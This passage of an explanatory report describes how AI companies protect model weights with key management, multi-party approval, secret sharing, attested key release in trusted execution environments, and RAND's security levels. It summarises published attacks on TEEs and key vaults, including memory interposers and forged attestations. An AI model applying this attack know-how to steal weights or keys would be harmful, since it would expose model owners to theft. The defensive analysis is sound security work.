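| Approval by a second person | Yes, unless the intruder also deceives or compromises that person |

#### Separating storage from keys

AWS describes customers who want one team to manage access to stored data and another to manage access to the encryption keys. An attacker who compromised an administrator on only one team could then not read the model weights, because that requires both a copy of the encrypted files and permission to decrypt them.

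Keeping the master key separate from the weights works only if no single administrator controls both. Someone usually has authority over everything in an AWS account, and the intruder Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe has taken over such a person's account. The company can keep the master key in one AWS account and the weights in another, with different administrators. Neither team may control the inference server, because it needs access to both the key and the weights.

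#### Rules above the administrator

AWS also lets a company set restrictions, called service control policies, that apply across many accounts and that an administrator of one account can't remove. AWS suggests using them to limit who can disable key rotation. A company could also use one to stop ordinary administrators from changing the policy of the key that protects its weights.

If the restriction only forbids policy edits, the administrator could still create a grant, or take on the inference server's role and use that role's permission to decrypt. The restriction must therefore also block new grants and changes to any role that can decrypt. An intruder who takes over the company's central management account can remove the restriction, so very few people should have access to that account.

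#### Approval by several people

AWS requires several of its own operators to approve certain commands to its HSMs. Each operator has a hardware token containing a private signing key. Two operators sign the command, and AWS sends both signatures to the HSM. According to AWS, the HSM checks the signatures and then checks whether those operators together satisfy the rule for that command. Taking over one operator's laptop or the server that delivers the command isn't enough to get a command approved.

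An AI company can apply the same idea to key policies. An employee proposes a change, a colleague approves it, and a program makes the edit. No employee has standing permission to edit the policy. The program does have that permission, so it must be at least as well protected as an administrator's account. The colleague also has to understand the change, because someone who approves every request adds no security.

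Requiring two people for every change would slow the response to a break-in. A company could instead let one person disable a key or remove a caller's access, and require two people to add a caller or destroy a key. A malicious employee acting alone could then cause an outage but couldn't decrypt the weights.

### Splitting a key among several people

Approval rules need a trusted device or program to enforce them, while secret sharing builds the approval requirement into the key itself. The owner splits a key into n shares so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

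Shamir's method uses a straight line to let any two of three people recover a secret. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can use their points to determine the line and find the secret, but one person can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

For example, take the secret 7 and a randomly chosen slope of 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 matters:

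f(x) = 7 + 5x mod 11

The three shares are:

- f(1) = 12 mod 11 = 1, giving the share (1, 1)
- f(2) = 17 mod 11 = 6, giving the share (2, 6)
- f(3) = 22 mod 11 = 0, giving the share (3, 0)

Suppose the first two people combine their shares. They calculate the slope:

(6 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 5

They then go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0:

f(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

The second and third people get the same result. The line through their points has slope (0 − 6) / (3 − 2) = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Going back two steps from x = 2 to x = 0 gives 6 − 10 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11.

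One person alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of (1, 1) knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 1 modulo 11. The slope would be 1 if the secret were 0, for example, or 2 if the secret were 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner picked the slope at random from all 11 values, so every secret remains equally likely.

For a real key, the owner either uses much larger numbers or splits the key one byte at a time. To require three people instead of two, the owner uses a curve with an x<sup>2</sup> term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve.

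Barker and Barker require this property of any method for splitting keys, which rules out cutting a key in half. Someone with half of a 128-bit key would have only 64 bits left to guess. At a billion billion guesses per second, finding them would take at most about 18 seconds.

Splitting a key this way is useful for backups of important master keys. With a two-of-three split, the owner can lose one share and still recover the key, and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about it. But someone has to bring the shares together to use the key, and whoever controls the computer where this happens can copy the whole key and use it without the shares. Barker and Barker therefore require organisations to keep a split key as shares whenever it is outside a certified cryptographic module.

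*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) applies secret sharing to an AI service. The service publishes encrypted records of users' requests and the model's answers, so that others can check an answer by rerunning the model. Several key servers each hold a share of the private key that decrypts the records. They give their shares only to a TEE that proves it is running approved code. The TEE rebuilds the key, decrypts the disputed record and reruns the model.

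An attacker who takes over one key server in this design learns nothing useful. But every TEE that checks an answer temporarily holds the whole private key, so a flaw in one TEE could expose all the records encrypted for that key. AWS avoids this risk when its operators approve a command, because the HSM counts their signatures without releasing a key.

### Flaws in vault software

Many companies keep credentials, and sometimes encryption keys, in vault software they run themselves. In August 2025, the security company Cyata disclosed 14 flaws in two widely used vaults. SecurityWeek reported that nine were in HashiCorp Vault and five were in CyberArk's Conjur and its commercial version.

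The flaws could defeat several steps of a decrypt request. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some let an attacker bypass authentication or impersonate another user, which defeats the identity check. Others let a user gain extra permissions or steal a root token, a credential with full control of the vault, so the policy check no longer limits them. The most serious let an attacker run their own code on the vault's server over the network. Such an attacker can bypass both checks and may be able to read keys from the server's memory without creating a log entry.

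Cyata told CyberArk in late May about the flaws in CyberArk's software. CyberArk notified its customers and publicly announced patches on 15 July, weeks before Cyata published its findings. CyberArk knew of no attacks that had used the flaws. HashiCorp also released fixed versions. On 28 August it published another security bulletin, covering Vault versions up to 1.20.2, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HashiCorp security advisory (AV25-555)* (2025). Some customers who had just updated Vault probably had to update it again.

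If an attacker may have controlled a vault, its owner has to replace every credential in it and re-encrypt the data whose keys it held, because a patch doesn't invalidate anything already stolen. Keeping the master keys in an HSM reduces the damage. An intruder who takes over the software in front of the HSM may be able to send it decrypt requests, but can't copy the master keys to use after losing access.

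## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

A KMS that requires an attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE) won't return a data key to a thief who has only a stolen credential. Engineers call this attested key release. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST report, shows how to set it up for an encrypted AI model.

### From startup to data key

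An attestation contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the TEE loaded. A hash function turns any file into a short, fixed-length value, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different value. The owner computes the approved program's measurement in advance and writes it into the key policy.

Suppose an inference server has fetched a model's encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, W. It gets the data key, DEK, in seven steps:

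1. The TEE starts, and the hardware measures its code. Call the measurement m.
2. The program creates a temporary key pair: a public key, pk, and a private key, sk, which stays in the TEE's memory.
3. The program asks the KMS for a challenge, n, which is a random number that the KMS has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the challenge and the public key: A = Sign(m, Hash(n, pk)).
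5. The program sends A, pk and W to the KMS. The KMS checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, looks for m in its policy and recalculates Hash(n, pk).
6. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps W and returns Enc(pk, DEK).
7. The program decrypts the DEK with sk and uses it to decrypt the weights.

Apart from the challenge, this is the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for model weights. The computer outside the TEE relays all the messages but never has access to the unencrypted DEK.

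Bartock and colleagues divide the checking among three services. An Intel service verifies the hardware's signature and returns a signed token. A key broker compares the token with the owner's policy and, if it matches, requests the key from the KMS. The KMS then applies its own policy, so a mistake in one policy doesn't release the key if the other is correct. However, the broker receives the key before encrypting it for the TEE, so an attacker who took over the broker could copy the key.

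### Why the public key and the challenge matter

An attacker who controls the host computer can read and change every message between the TEE and the KMS. If the hardware signed only the measurement, the attacker could take a genuine attestation from the TEE, attach their own public key and send both to the KMS. The KMS would find a valid signature and an approved measurement, and would return the data key encrypted with the attacker's key. Signing Hash(n, pk) prevents this because, if anyone replaced pk, the hash the KMS computes would not match the signed one.

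The challenge prevents attackers from reusing old attestations. Suppose an attacker copied sk out of a TEE and kept the attestation for the matching pk. Without a challenge, they could keep sending that attestation to the KMS and receiving the data key, even months after the TEE had shut down. With a challenge, the old attestation contains the wrong number, and the attacker can't get a new attestation without the hardware's signature.

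Some systems instead attach the attestation to a TLS connection and send secrets over it. This method, attested TLS, may be harder to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverted such connections so that the client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

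In the seven-step protocol above, the KMS encrypts the data key directly to pk, so an attacker who diverts the connection cannot decrypt the data key without sk.

### Two owners and one TEE

The model's owner and the user may each want to check the TEE before trusting it. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that lets both do so. LoRA specialises a model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. In this service, one company owns a private adapter for a public model, another has confidential prompts, and neither trusts the cloud company that runs the server. The service runs in Intel TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine.

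The adapter's owner holds the key that decrypts it. The owner checks four conditions before sending the key, and the client checks the same four before sending a prompt:

- The signature on the attestation is valid.
- Intel's current records list the machine's TDX software, and the component that signs its attestations, as up to date.
- The machine started with Secure Boot, which accepts only signed startup software, and everything it loaded matches an approved version.
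- The signed data matches this party's own challenge and connection.

For the last condition, the service hashes the challenge together with the TLS connection's public key, the session number, the party's role (owner or client) and a few other values. It uses SHA-512, whose 64-byte output exactly fills the space that TDX leaves in an attestation for a program's own data. The service sends secrets over attested TLS, so Sardar's finding is relevant to it.

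Once the owner sends the key, the service decrypts the adapter with AES-256-GCM. The authentication tag also covers the adapter's identity and a hash of its contents, so the cloud company can't substitute a different adapter. The service then passes the checked data directly from memory to the program that runs the model. If it read the files from disk again, the cloud company could change them after the check.

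Before one of the tests, an automatic update changed three entries in the server's startup menu. TDX itself was still up to date, but the startup record no longer matched the approved version, so the owner's software did not release the key. This was the correct response, although the update was harmless. A company that uses attested release therefore has to approve the new measurements before each update, or its servers will fail to load their models when they next restart.

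Li and colleagues tested the service with three models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that it added between 0.23 and 0.27 seconds per request. The median request took 14% longer with the smallest model but only 2.6% longer with the largest, because the larger model took longer to run. The answers were identical, token for token, to those from running the model directly on the same machine. Both versions ran inside TDX, so these figures exclude any slowdown from TDX. After receiving the key, the largest model took an average of 29 seconds to start up before it could answer.

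### Extending the protection to GPUs

Li and colleagues ran these models entirely on the CPU. Larger models need GPUs, so the weights and prompts must travel between the CPU and GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches.

#### GPUs with their own protection

Some GPUs can isolate their memory, disable debugging and sign their own attestations. The owner can then arrange for only the GPU to receive the data key. Programs on the CPU pass the encrypted weights to the GPU but cannot read them.

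Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU with a key the two chips have agreed on. Nvidia's GPUs work this way. Intel explains that a GPU "on its own is not a complete TEE", because a protected virtual machine on the CPU supplies the measurements needed to trust the GPU and sends data to it. The KMS therefore needs to check attestations for both chips before releasing a key. When Li and colleagues tested an Nvidia H20, they sent it a fresh challenge and checked the GPU's signed report, its certificates and the result from Nvidia's attestation service.

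Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design of Nvidia's Hopper generation from scattered sources, because Nvidia hasn't published full specifications.

#### GPUs attached to a protected CPU

An owner can also attach an ordinary GPU to a TEE on the CPU. The hardware, or the software that manages the virtual machines, then lets only the TEE use the GPU. Alternatively, the owner can treat the whole virtual machine, including its GPU, as the TEE. This is simpler to set up, but it puts an operating system and all its services inside the protected area, where a bug in any of them could expose the weights.

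Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data crosses from the CPU to the GPU unencrypted. The approach also leaves the GPU without protections of its own unless the owner adds them. They suggest encrypting and isolating the GPU's memory and turning off its debugging features.

Under either approach, the owner of a model too large for one GPU also has to protect the links between GPUs. The 140-gigabyte model from the stolen bucket is one example, since an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

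### What the protection costs

Whether a model runs on a CPU or a GPU affects its speed far more than the TEE does. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran AI safety tests inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, so that an auditor and a model's owner could work together without showing each other their data. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran 400 prompts one at a time, taken from conversations about hotels and restaurants, with answers of up to 64 tokens. Both teams used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

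| Team | Hardware | Protection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 4 CPU cores | Nitro Enclave | 1.84 |
| Schnabl and colleagues | 4 CPU cores | None | 2.04 |
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 CPU cores | None | 3.54 |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Nvidia L40S GPU | None | 202 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 virtual CPUs | Intel TDX | 1.98 |
| Li and colleagues | Nvidia TITAN RTX GPU | None | 36.1 |
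| Li and colleagues | Nvidia H20 GPU | Nvidia's confidential mode | 72.5 |

The model ran about 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of unprotected cores. The difference in price was larger, because the team had to rent an eight-core server to give the enclave four cores. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on four unprotected cores and $0.12 on the L40S. That GPU ran the model at 16-bit precision, whereas every other test in the table used a compressed 4-bit version.

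The protected H20 was more than 36 times as fast as the protected CPU, which makes it practical for a chat service. But Li and colleagues didn't test the H20 with its confidential mode off, so their results don't show how much that mode slows a GPU down. Comparing the H20 with the TITAN RTX doesn't show this either, because the TITAN RTX is a different, older chip.

### Mistakes that defeat attestation

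Even if the hardware works perfectly, a company can write a policy that releases keys to the wrong program, or approve a program that leaks them.

#### Debug mode

TEEs often have a debug mode that lets developers inspect a running program, and attackers can use it too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can get the key, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE. The KMS should refuse any attestation that shows debug mode is on. Li and colleagues kept their diagnostic options out of the program they used in production. Their test versions had different measurements, so a policy that listed only the production version would reject them.

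#### Policies that are too broad

A common shortcut during development is to let engineers decrypt the weights without an attestation. If this exception stays in the policy, a thief can bypass the TEE by stealing an engineer's credential.

A policy can also be too broad if it requires a TEE but doesn't specify the program. Anyone can rent a genuine TEE from a cloud company and run their own code in it. The hardware would produce a valid attestation for that code, and the KMS would release the key.

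Sample code can introduce similar mistakes. To keep their demonstration simple, Bartock and colleagues put the key broker's administrator password in an unencrypted settings file for the AI program and turned off the check of the broker's TLS certificate. They warn readers not to store secrets this way in a real system. If someone copied the file into production, an intruder on that server could steal the password and log in to the broker as its administrator.

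#### Builds that nobody else can check

A measurement identifies a compiled program, which people can't easily read. If the owner reviews the source code but someone else compiles it, that person could add a few lines that send the weights elsewhere. The measurement would then match the harmful program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's TEE, states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

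Reproducible builds address the first problem. Developers remove anything that makes the output vary, such as dates and the order in which tools process files, so the same source code always produces the same program. Each party compiles the code independently and checks that it gets the same measurement. Every stage has to be reproducible: compiling the program, packaging it with its libraries, and turning the package into an image the TEE can load.

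If a company can't make its builds reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source. The company could also use a program that an independent organisation has already built and checked. Neither option helps with bugs in the source code or the libraries it uses, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend including as few libraries as possible.

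The security of a TEE also depends on the tools used to build its software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that developers were downloading tools for Intel's TEE over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced those tools with versions that added malicious code to every program built with them.

#### Old programs that can still get keys

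Suppose a company finds a bug in its inference program that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE. It fixes the bug, adds the new program's measurement to the key policy and updates all its servers. If it forgets to remove the old measurement, an attacker who controls a server can start the old program and pass attestation. The KMS then releases the data key to that program, and the attacker can use the bug to read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

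A company usually has to allow both versions of the program for a while so that servers still running the old one can restart. It should set a date for removing the old version's measurement, but remove it immediately if the update fixes a serious flaw, even if some servers then can't reload their models.

The same applies to the chip maker's software, which is why Li and colleagues required up-to-date TDX components. But an attacker may be able to fake the version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access and extracts the secret seed from which each AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. With the seed, an attacker could calculate the signing key for the newest version and claim to be running that version.

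### Physical attacks on TEEs

In 2025 and 2026, several teams showed that someone with access to a server's memory modules could break the TEEs most widely used in data centres. All four attacks in the table use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. DDR5 is the type of memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor. Intel SGX is an older TEE that protects a single program, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX each protect a virtual machine.

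| Attack | TEEs affected | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access to install the board | Readable data from SGX; a way to add backdoors to AMD virtual machines |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, or tampering before delivery | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access | Encryption keys, and in some cases attestation keys |
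| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | Readable data from TDX virtual machines; a way to forge TDX measurements |

None of the attacks needs expensive equipment. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap device costs less than $1,000, and The Hacker News (2025) reports the same for TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159.

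#### Why encrypted memory wasn't enough

These TEEs encrypt everything they write to memory, but they don't use a new nonce for each write, as AES-GCM would. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Under the same key, writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap team used such repeats to build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their plaintexts.

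DDRop exploits a different weakness. The processor can't tell whether encrypted data in memory is the latest version. The DDRop board discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly.

*TEE Anchor* reports that correcting the repeated ciphertexts requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update can't fix machines already in use. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. Chip makers dropped that protection in servers to support much larger memory.

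#### What an attacker can do with an attestation key

An attacker who extracts a machine's attestation key can sign any measurement. They can generate their own key pair, request a fresh challenge from the KMS and sign a statement that the approved program holds the private key. The challenge, public key and signature all pass the KMS's checks, so it releases the data key to a program running outside any TEE.

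DDRop fakes an attestation without stealing the attestation key. The attacker starts a virtual machine (VM) with a program of their choice, then replaces the VM's recorded measurement with that of an approved program, and the processor itself signs the false measurement.

GPU protection depends on the CPU's TEE and can fail with it. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers used stolen attestation keys to bypass Nvidia's protection, so an attacker can run AI workloads without a TEE. A user who checked the attestations would have no sign that the server could read their prompts.

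#### The chip makers' replies

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by saying their TEEs aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel decided not to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 attack doesn't change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD doesn't plan to provide any mitigation.

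Intel suggested one defence against Battering RAM, a stronger mode on its newer server processors that checks whether someone has altered the encrypted memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that against DDRop, this mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own. The forged measurement is enough to obtain a data key. The team told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it.

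Intel and AMD had stated these limits before the attacks appeared, and their replies are consistent with those earlier statements. But many customers use a TEE because they don't want to trust the cloud company, which has physical access to every server. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that can legally demand access.

#### Attacks that need only software

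Physical security doesn't stop every attack on a TEE. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud operator can use software alone to read and change the memory of AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines, or forge valid attestations. The attack interferes with the processor's startup, so important memory protections never take effect. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack on AMD processors, which recovers data that a protected virtual machine left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned that flaw a vulnerability number.

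These attacks require control of the server's most privileged software. An ordinary user of a chat service doesn't have that control, but a hacker who has broken into the cloud company might, and TEEs are supposed to protect against such a hacker.

### Designing for a TEE that might fail

An attacker can use an attack like TEE.fail without entering an AI company's data centre, by buying a server with the same type of processor and extracting its attestation key at home. If the company's key policy accepts any genuine Intel processor with the right measurement, it will accept that server. The policy should therefore list the individual machines allowed to receive keys. Intel notes that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations formally endorse the machines they run, and points out that guarded data centres make physical attacks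 harder.

A list of machines doesn't help if the attacker works at the data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes customers who distrust the cloud company as the operator of the server's software but have to trust it not to attack the hardware. Attested release is therefore very useful to a model's owner who mainly fears hackers, but much less useful to one who fears the cloud company or a government that can give it orders.

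Accepting several types of TEE increases the risk of leaking secrets, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. If a company allows both Intel and AMD servers to decrypt its weights, for example, an attacker can target whichever is weaker. By contrast, Schnabl and colleagues observe that running the same audit on different TEEs makes the result more trustworthy, because an attacker would have to break all of them to fake it.

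Attestation works better as an addition to other access requirements than as a replacement for them. If the KMS also requires a credential and accepts requests only from the company's private network, an attacker can't get a key with a forged attestation alone. If the company finds that a machine has forged an attestation, it should remove that machine from the policy and assume that the attacker has every data key the machine requested.

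The company also has to decide where to run the KMS. A cloud provider's own KMS is the easiest choice and may check attestations automatically, but an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account can remove the attestation requirement. One alternative suggested by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is for the company to run a KMS on its own machines, outside that account. It must then protect the keys and write the attestation checks correctly. If a check doesn't verify a signature properly, an attacker could replace the approved program with their own.

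The owner can also run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the master key never leaves it. RAND's strictest security levels for model weights effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage. If the KMS keeps its master key only in such a TEE's memory, the key is lost when the TEE shuts down, and the owner can no longer decrypt the stored weights. The owner therefore has to keep the TEE running at all times.

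In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the use of TEEs for AI systems as the fourth most important priority in AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module built specifically to hold model weights, which doesn't yet exist as a standard product, ranked eighth.

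## Who can decrypt model weights

Attested key release controls which servers can decrypt a finished model. The company that owns the model also trains and tests it, copies it to other data centres and keeps backups, and most of these steps require a program to read the weights.

### Where readable weights exist

| Place | What needs readable weights | What encryption at rest protects |
|---|---|---|
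| Training cluster | The training program, which changes the weights at every step | Nothing until the program saves a copy |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | A job that resumes training or tests the saved version | Every checkpoint that no job has loaded |
| Evaluation and research | The server that runs the model, and some research software | Stored copies only |
| Inference servers | The program that answers prompts | The stored copy that each server loads at startup |
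| Partner clouds | The same program, on another company's hardware | The copy in the partner's storage, if the partner can't use the key |
| Backups | Nothing, until the company has to restore one | The whole backup |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the unencrypted weights that training produces. A company can harden its training machines, encrypt the finished model and immediately destroy the unencrypted copy. Or it can train the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypt the weights before they leave it, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them.

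Training jobs often have more access to checkpoint keys than they need. A job that only saves checkpoints needs permission to wrap data keys, but not to unwrap them. When it restarts, it needs to unwrap only the key for the checkpoint it loads. It never needs the keys to other projects' checkpoints.

Most people who test a model don't need to decrypt its weights, because they can send inputs to a server and study the outputs. It is harder to withhold the weights from researchers who study how a model computes its answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights.

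### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. SL3 should stop criminal groups and malicious employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND intended the levels as benchmarks for judging a company's security, not as a formal standard.

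| Level | Encryption and keys | Access to readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and across untrusted networks, on a best-effort basis | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of who had access |
| SL2 | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a KMS; authentication before decryption | Relevant employees, including the whole development team; weights only on servers, never on laptops |
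| SL3 | Keys on dedicated machines that the company shares with no other organisation | At most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with access on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies |
| SL4 | A key that a TEE generates and never releases | Only audited, signed code inside the TEE, which outputs nothing but the model's answers |
| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | Specialised hardware that holds the weights themselves, or a completely isolated network |

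#### Limiting people and output at SL3

At SL3, RAND would let approved researchers run their own code on the weights but limit how much data they could take out, for example to 1 GB a month for each of at most 50 accounts. RAND assumes that a thief would copy a compressed 4-bit version, which would be 500 GB for a trillion-parameter model. At that limit, one researcher would need about 42 years to take it out, and all 50 working together would need ten months. RAND recommends adding a large safety margin because even part of a model could be dangerous.

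Experts have disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The number matters less when interfaces let researchers run experiments without copying the weights, because those researchers pose much less risk than ones who have the files.

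SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A company that serves its model through a partner's cloud must therefore keep the partner from reading them, in practice by using a trusted execution environment (TEE).

#### Keeping the key in the TEE at SL4

At security level 4 (SL4), the key that decrypts the weights is generated inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and stays there, so a thief can't obtain it by stealing a credential or editing a key management service (KMS) policy.

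RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks. In 2024 it noted that GPUs' protections did not, and the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed that those of the main server processors don't either. A company using standard chips can follow the SL4 rules about keys but can't meet this requirement.

#### Losing the key for good at SL5

SL5 forbids any alternative way to recover a key. This prevents attackers from getting a key through a recovery process, for example by tricking an employee who handles recovery requests. It also means that losing a key makes the copy of the model encrypted with it permanently unreadable. RAND's catalogue of controls recommends regular backups of model weights, so a company following both documents would need several copies encrypted with different keys.

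A company can keep the weights on an isolated network that lets out at most 50 GB a month, or in a new kind of HSM built to run AI models. Unlike an ordinary HSM, the new device would hold the weights as well as the key, and would output only answers or the results of limited further training. RAND says the device's case should meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels. To know what to build, a company would need guidance from national security agencies, which RAND recommends seeking.

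RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, the use of attested TEEs, was an important next step.

### How the framework has developed

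The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is turning RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

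The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Only training, inference and some interpretability research happen there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Two enclaves can't have a direct network connection, so a company that wants to move a large model between them has to carry it on encrypted disks. It has to send the key separately, since a thief who stole both the disks and the key could read the weights.

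Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop the host computer from reading the weights. The AI chip would receive encrypted data, block the host's access to its memory and only then decrypt the data. It would encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because their memory isolation depends on a TEE on the CPU.

Gekker and colleagues list a tamper-proof module among their priorities, which is a version of RAND's proposed HSM. They cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to take several years. They also ask who would generate, hold and replace its keys. With today's TEEs, the chip maker does this by default, and a government or AI company might not accept that for its most sensitive models.

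RAND has also applied the five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better. These are harder than weights to protect with encryption because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach the top level.

### Where to run the KMS

Each of the three locations for a KMS that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe removes some risks and adds or leaves others.

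| Location | Risk it removes | Risk it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner's account at the cloud company that runs the model | Mistakes in building a KMS and, with some providers, in writing attestation checks | An intruder who takes over the account, or the cloud company itself, may be able to decrypt the weights |
| A machine the owner runs elsewhere | Control of the cloud account no longer gives control of the key | Requests cross an outside network, and the owner has to build the KMS and its attestation checks correctly |
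| The TEE that runs the model | Requests stay inside the TEE, and the key never leaves it | The owner still has to build the KMS, and a flaw in the TEE can expose the master key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that running the KMS on the owner's machine eliminates the danger of an intruder editing the policy. This is true of an intruder in the cloud account, but an attacker can instead target whoever administers the owner's machine. Moving the KMS there helps most if different people administer the machine and the cloud account.

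A KMS inside the TEE satisfies RAND's rule for SL4, but it is awkward to use across many servers. If every TEE generates its own key, the company has to encrypt the weights separately for each one. If the TEEs share a key, each must check another's attestation before sending it the key, and an attacker who breaks one TEE can decrypt every copy of the weights encrypted with that key. Some TEEs also lack a reliable source of secret random numbers, which a KMS needs to generate keys.

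For most companies, the cloud provider's KMS is probably the safest choice, because a badly built KMS is more likely than a dishonest cloud provider. A separate machine makes sense for a company that has a strong security team and worries about its cloud administrators. A company that must keep the weights secret from the cloud provider needs the key to stay in the TEE, despite the risk of physical attacks.

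### Keeping the KMS offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server has to load the weights, then connecting it automatically or by hand.

Suppose a model runs on 1,000 servers and each restarts about once a month, so on average one of them needs the key every 43 minutes. If the company connected the KMS for each restart, the KMS would be online many times a day. If the company instead connected it for half an hour every 12 hours, it would be unreachable about 96% of the time. A server that crashed just after the KMS went offline would have to wait 11.5 hours for the key, but on average fewer than eight servers would be waiting.

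Connecting the KMS only on a schedule works less well after a power cut, when every server needs the key at once. The company would have to connect it outside the schedule, and an attacker could cause an outage to make that happen. If the KMS connects automatically when a server restarts, an attacker who can restart a server can bring the KMS online. An employee who connects it by hand can first check why the server restarted. The company can also limit each connection to the servers it expects to need the key, so that a thief can't decrypt the weights elsewhere while the KMS is online.

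### What official texts require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the more detailed official rules. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists measures for weights that a company hasn't released:

- The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- It encrypts stored and moving weights with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into a computer.
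- It decrypts weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
- It uses attested TEEs "as appropriate".
- It authorises each person and program that can access the weights, and reviews the list at least every six months.

Saving decrypted weights to a server's own disk for faster restarts would break the rule about memory, as would keeping a readable copy on a researcher's workstation.

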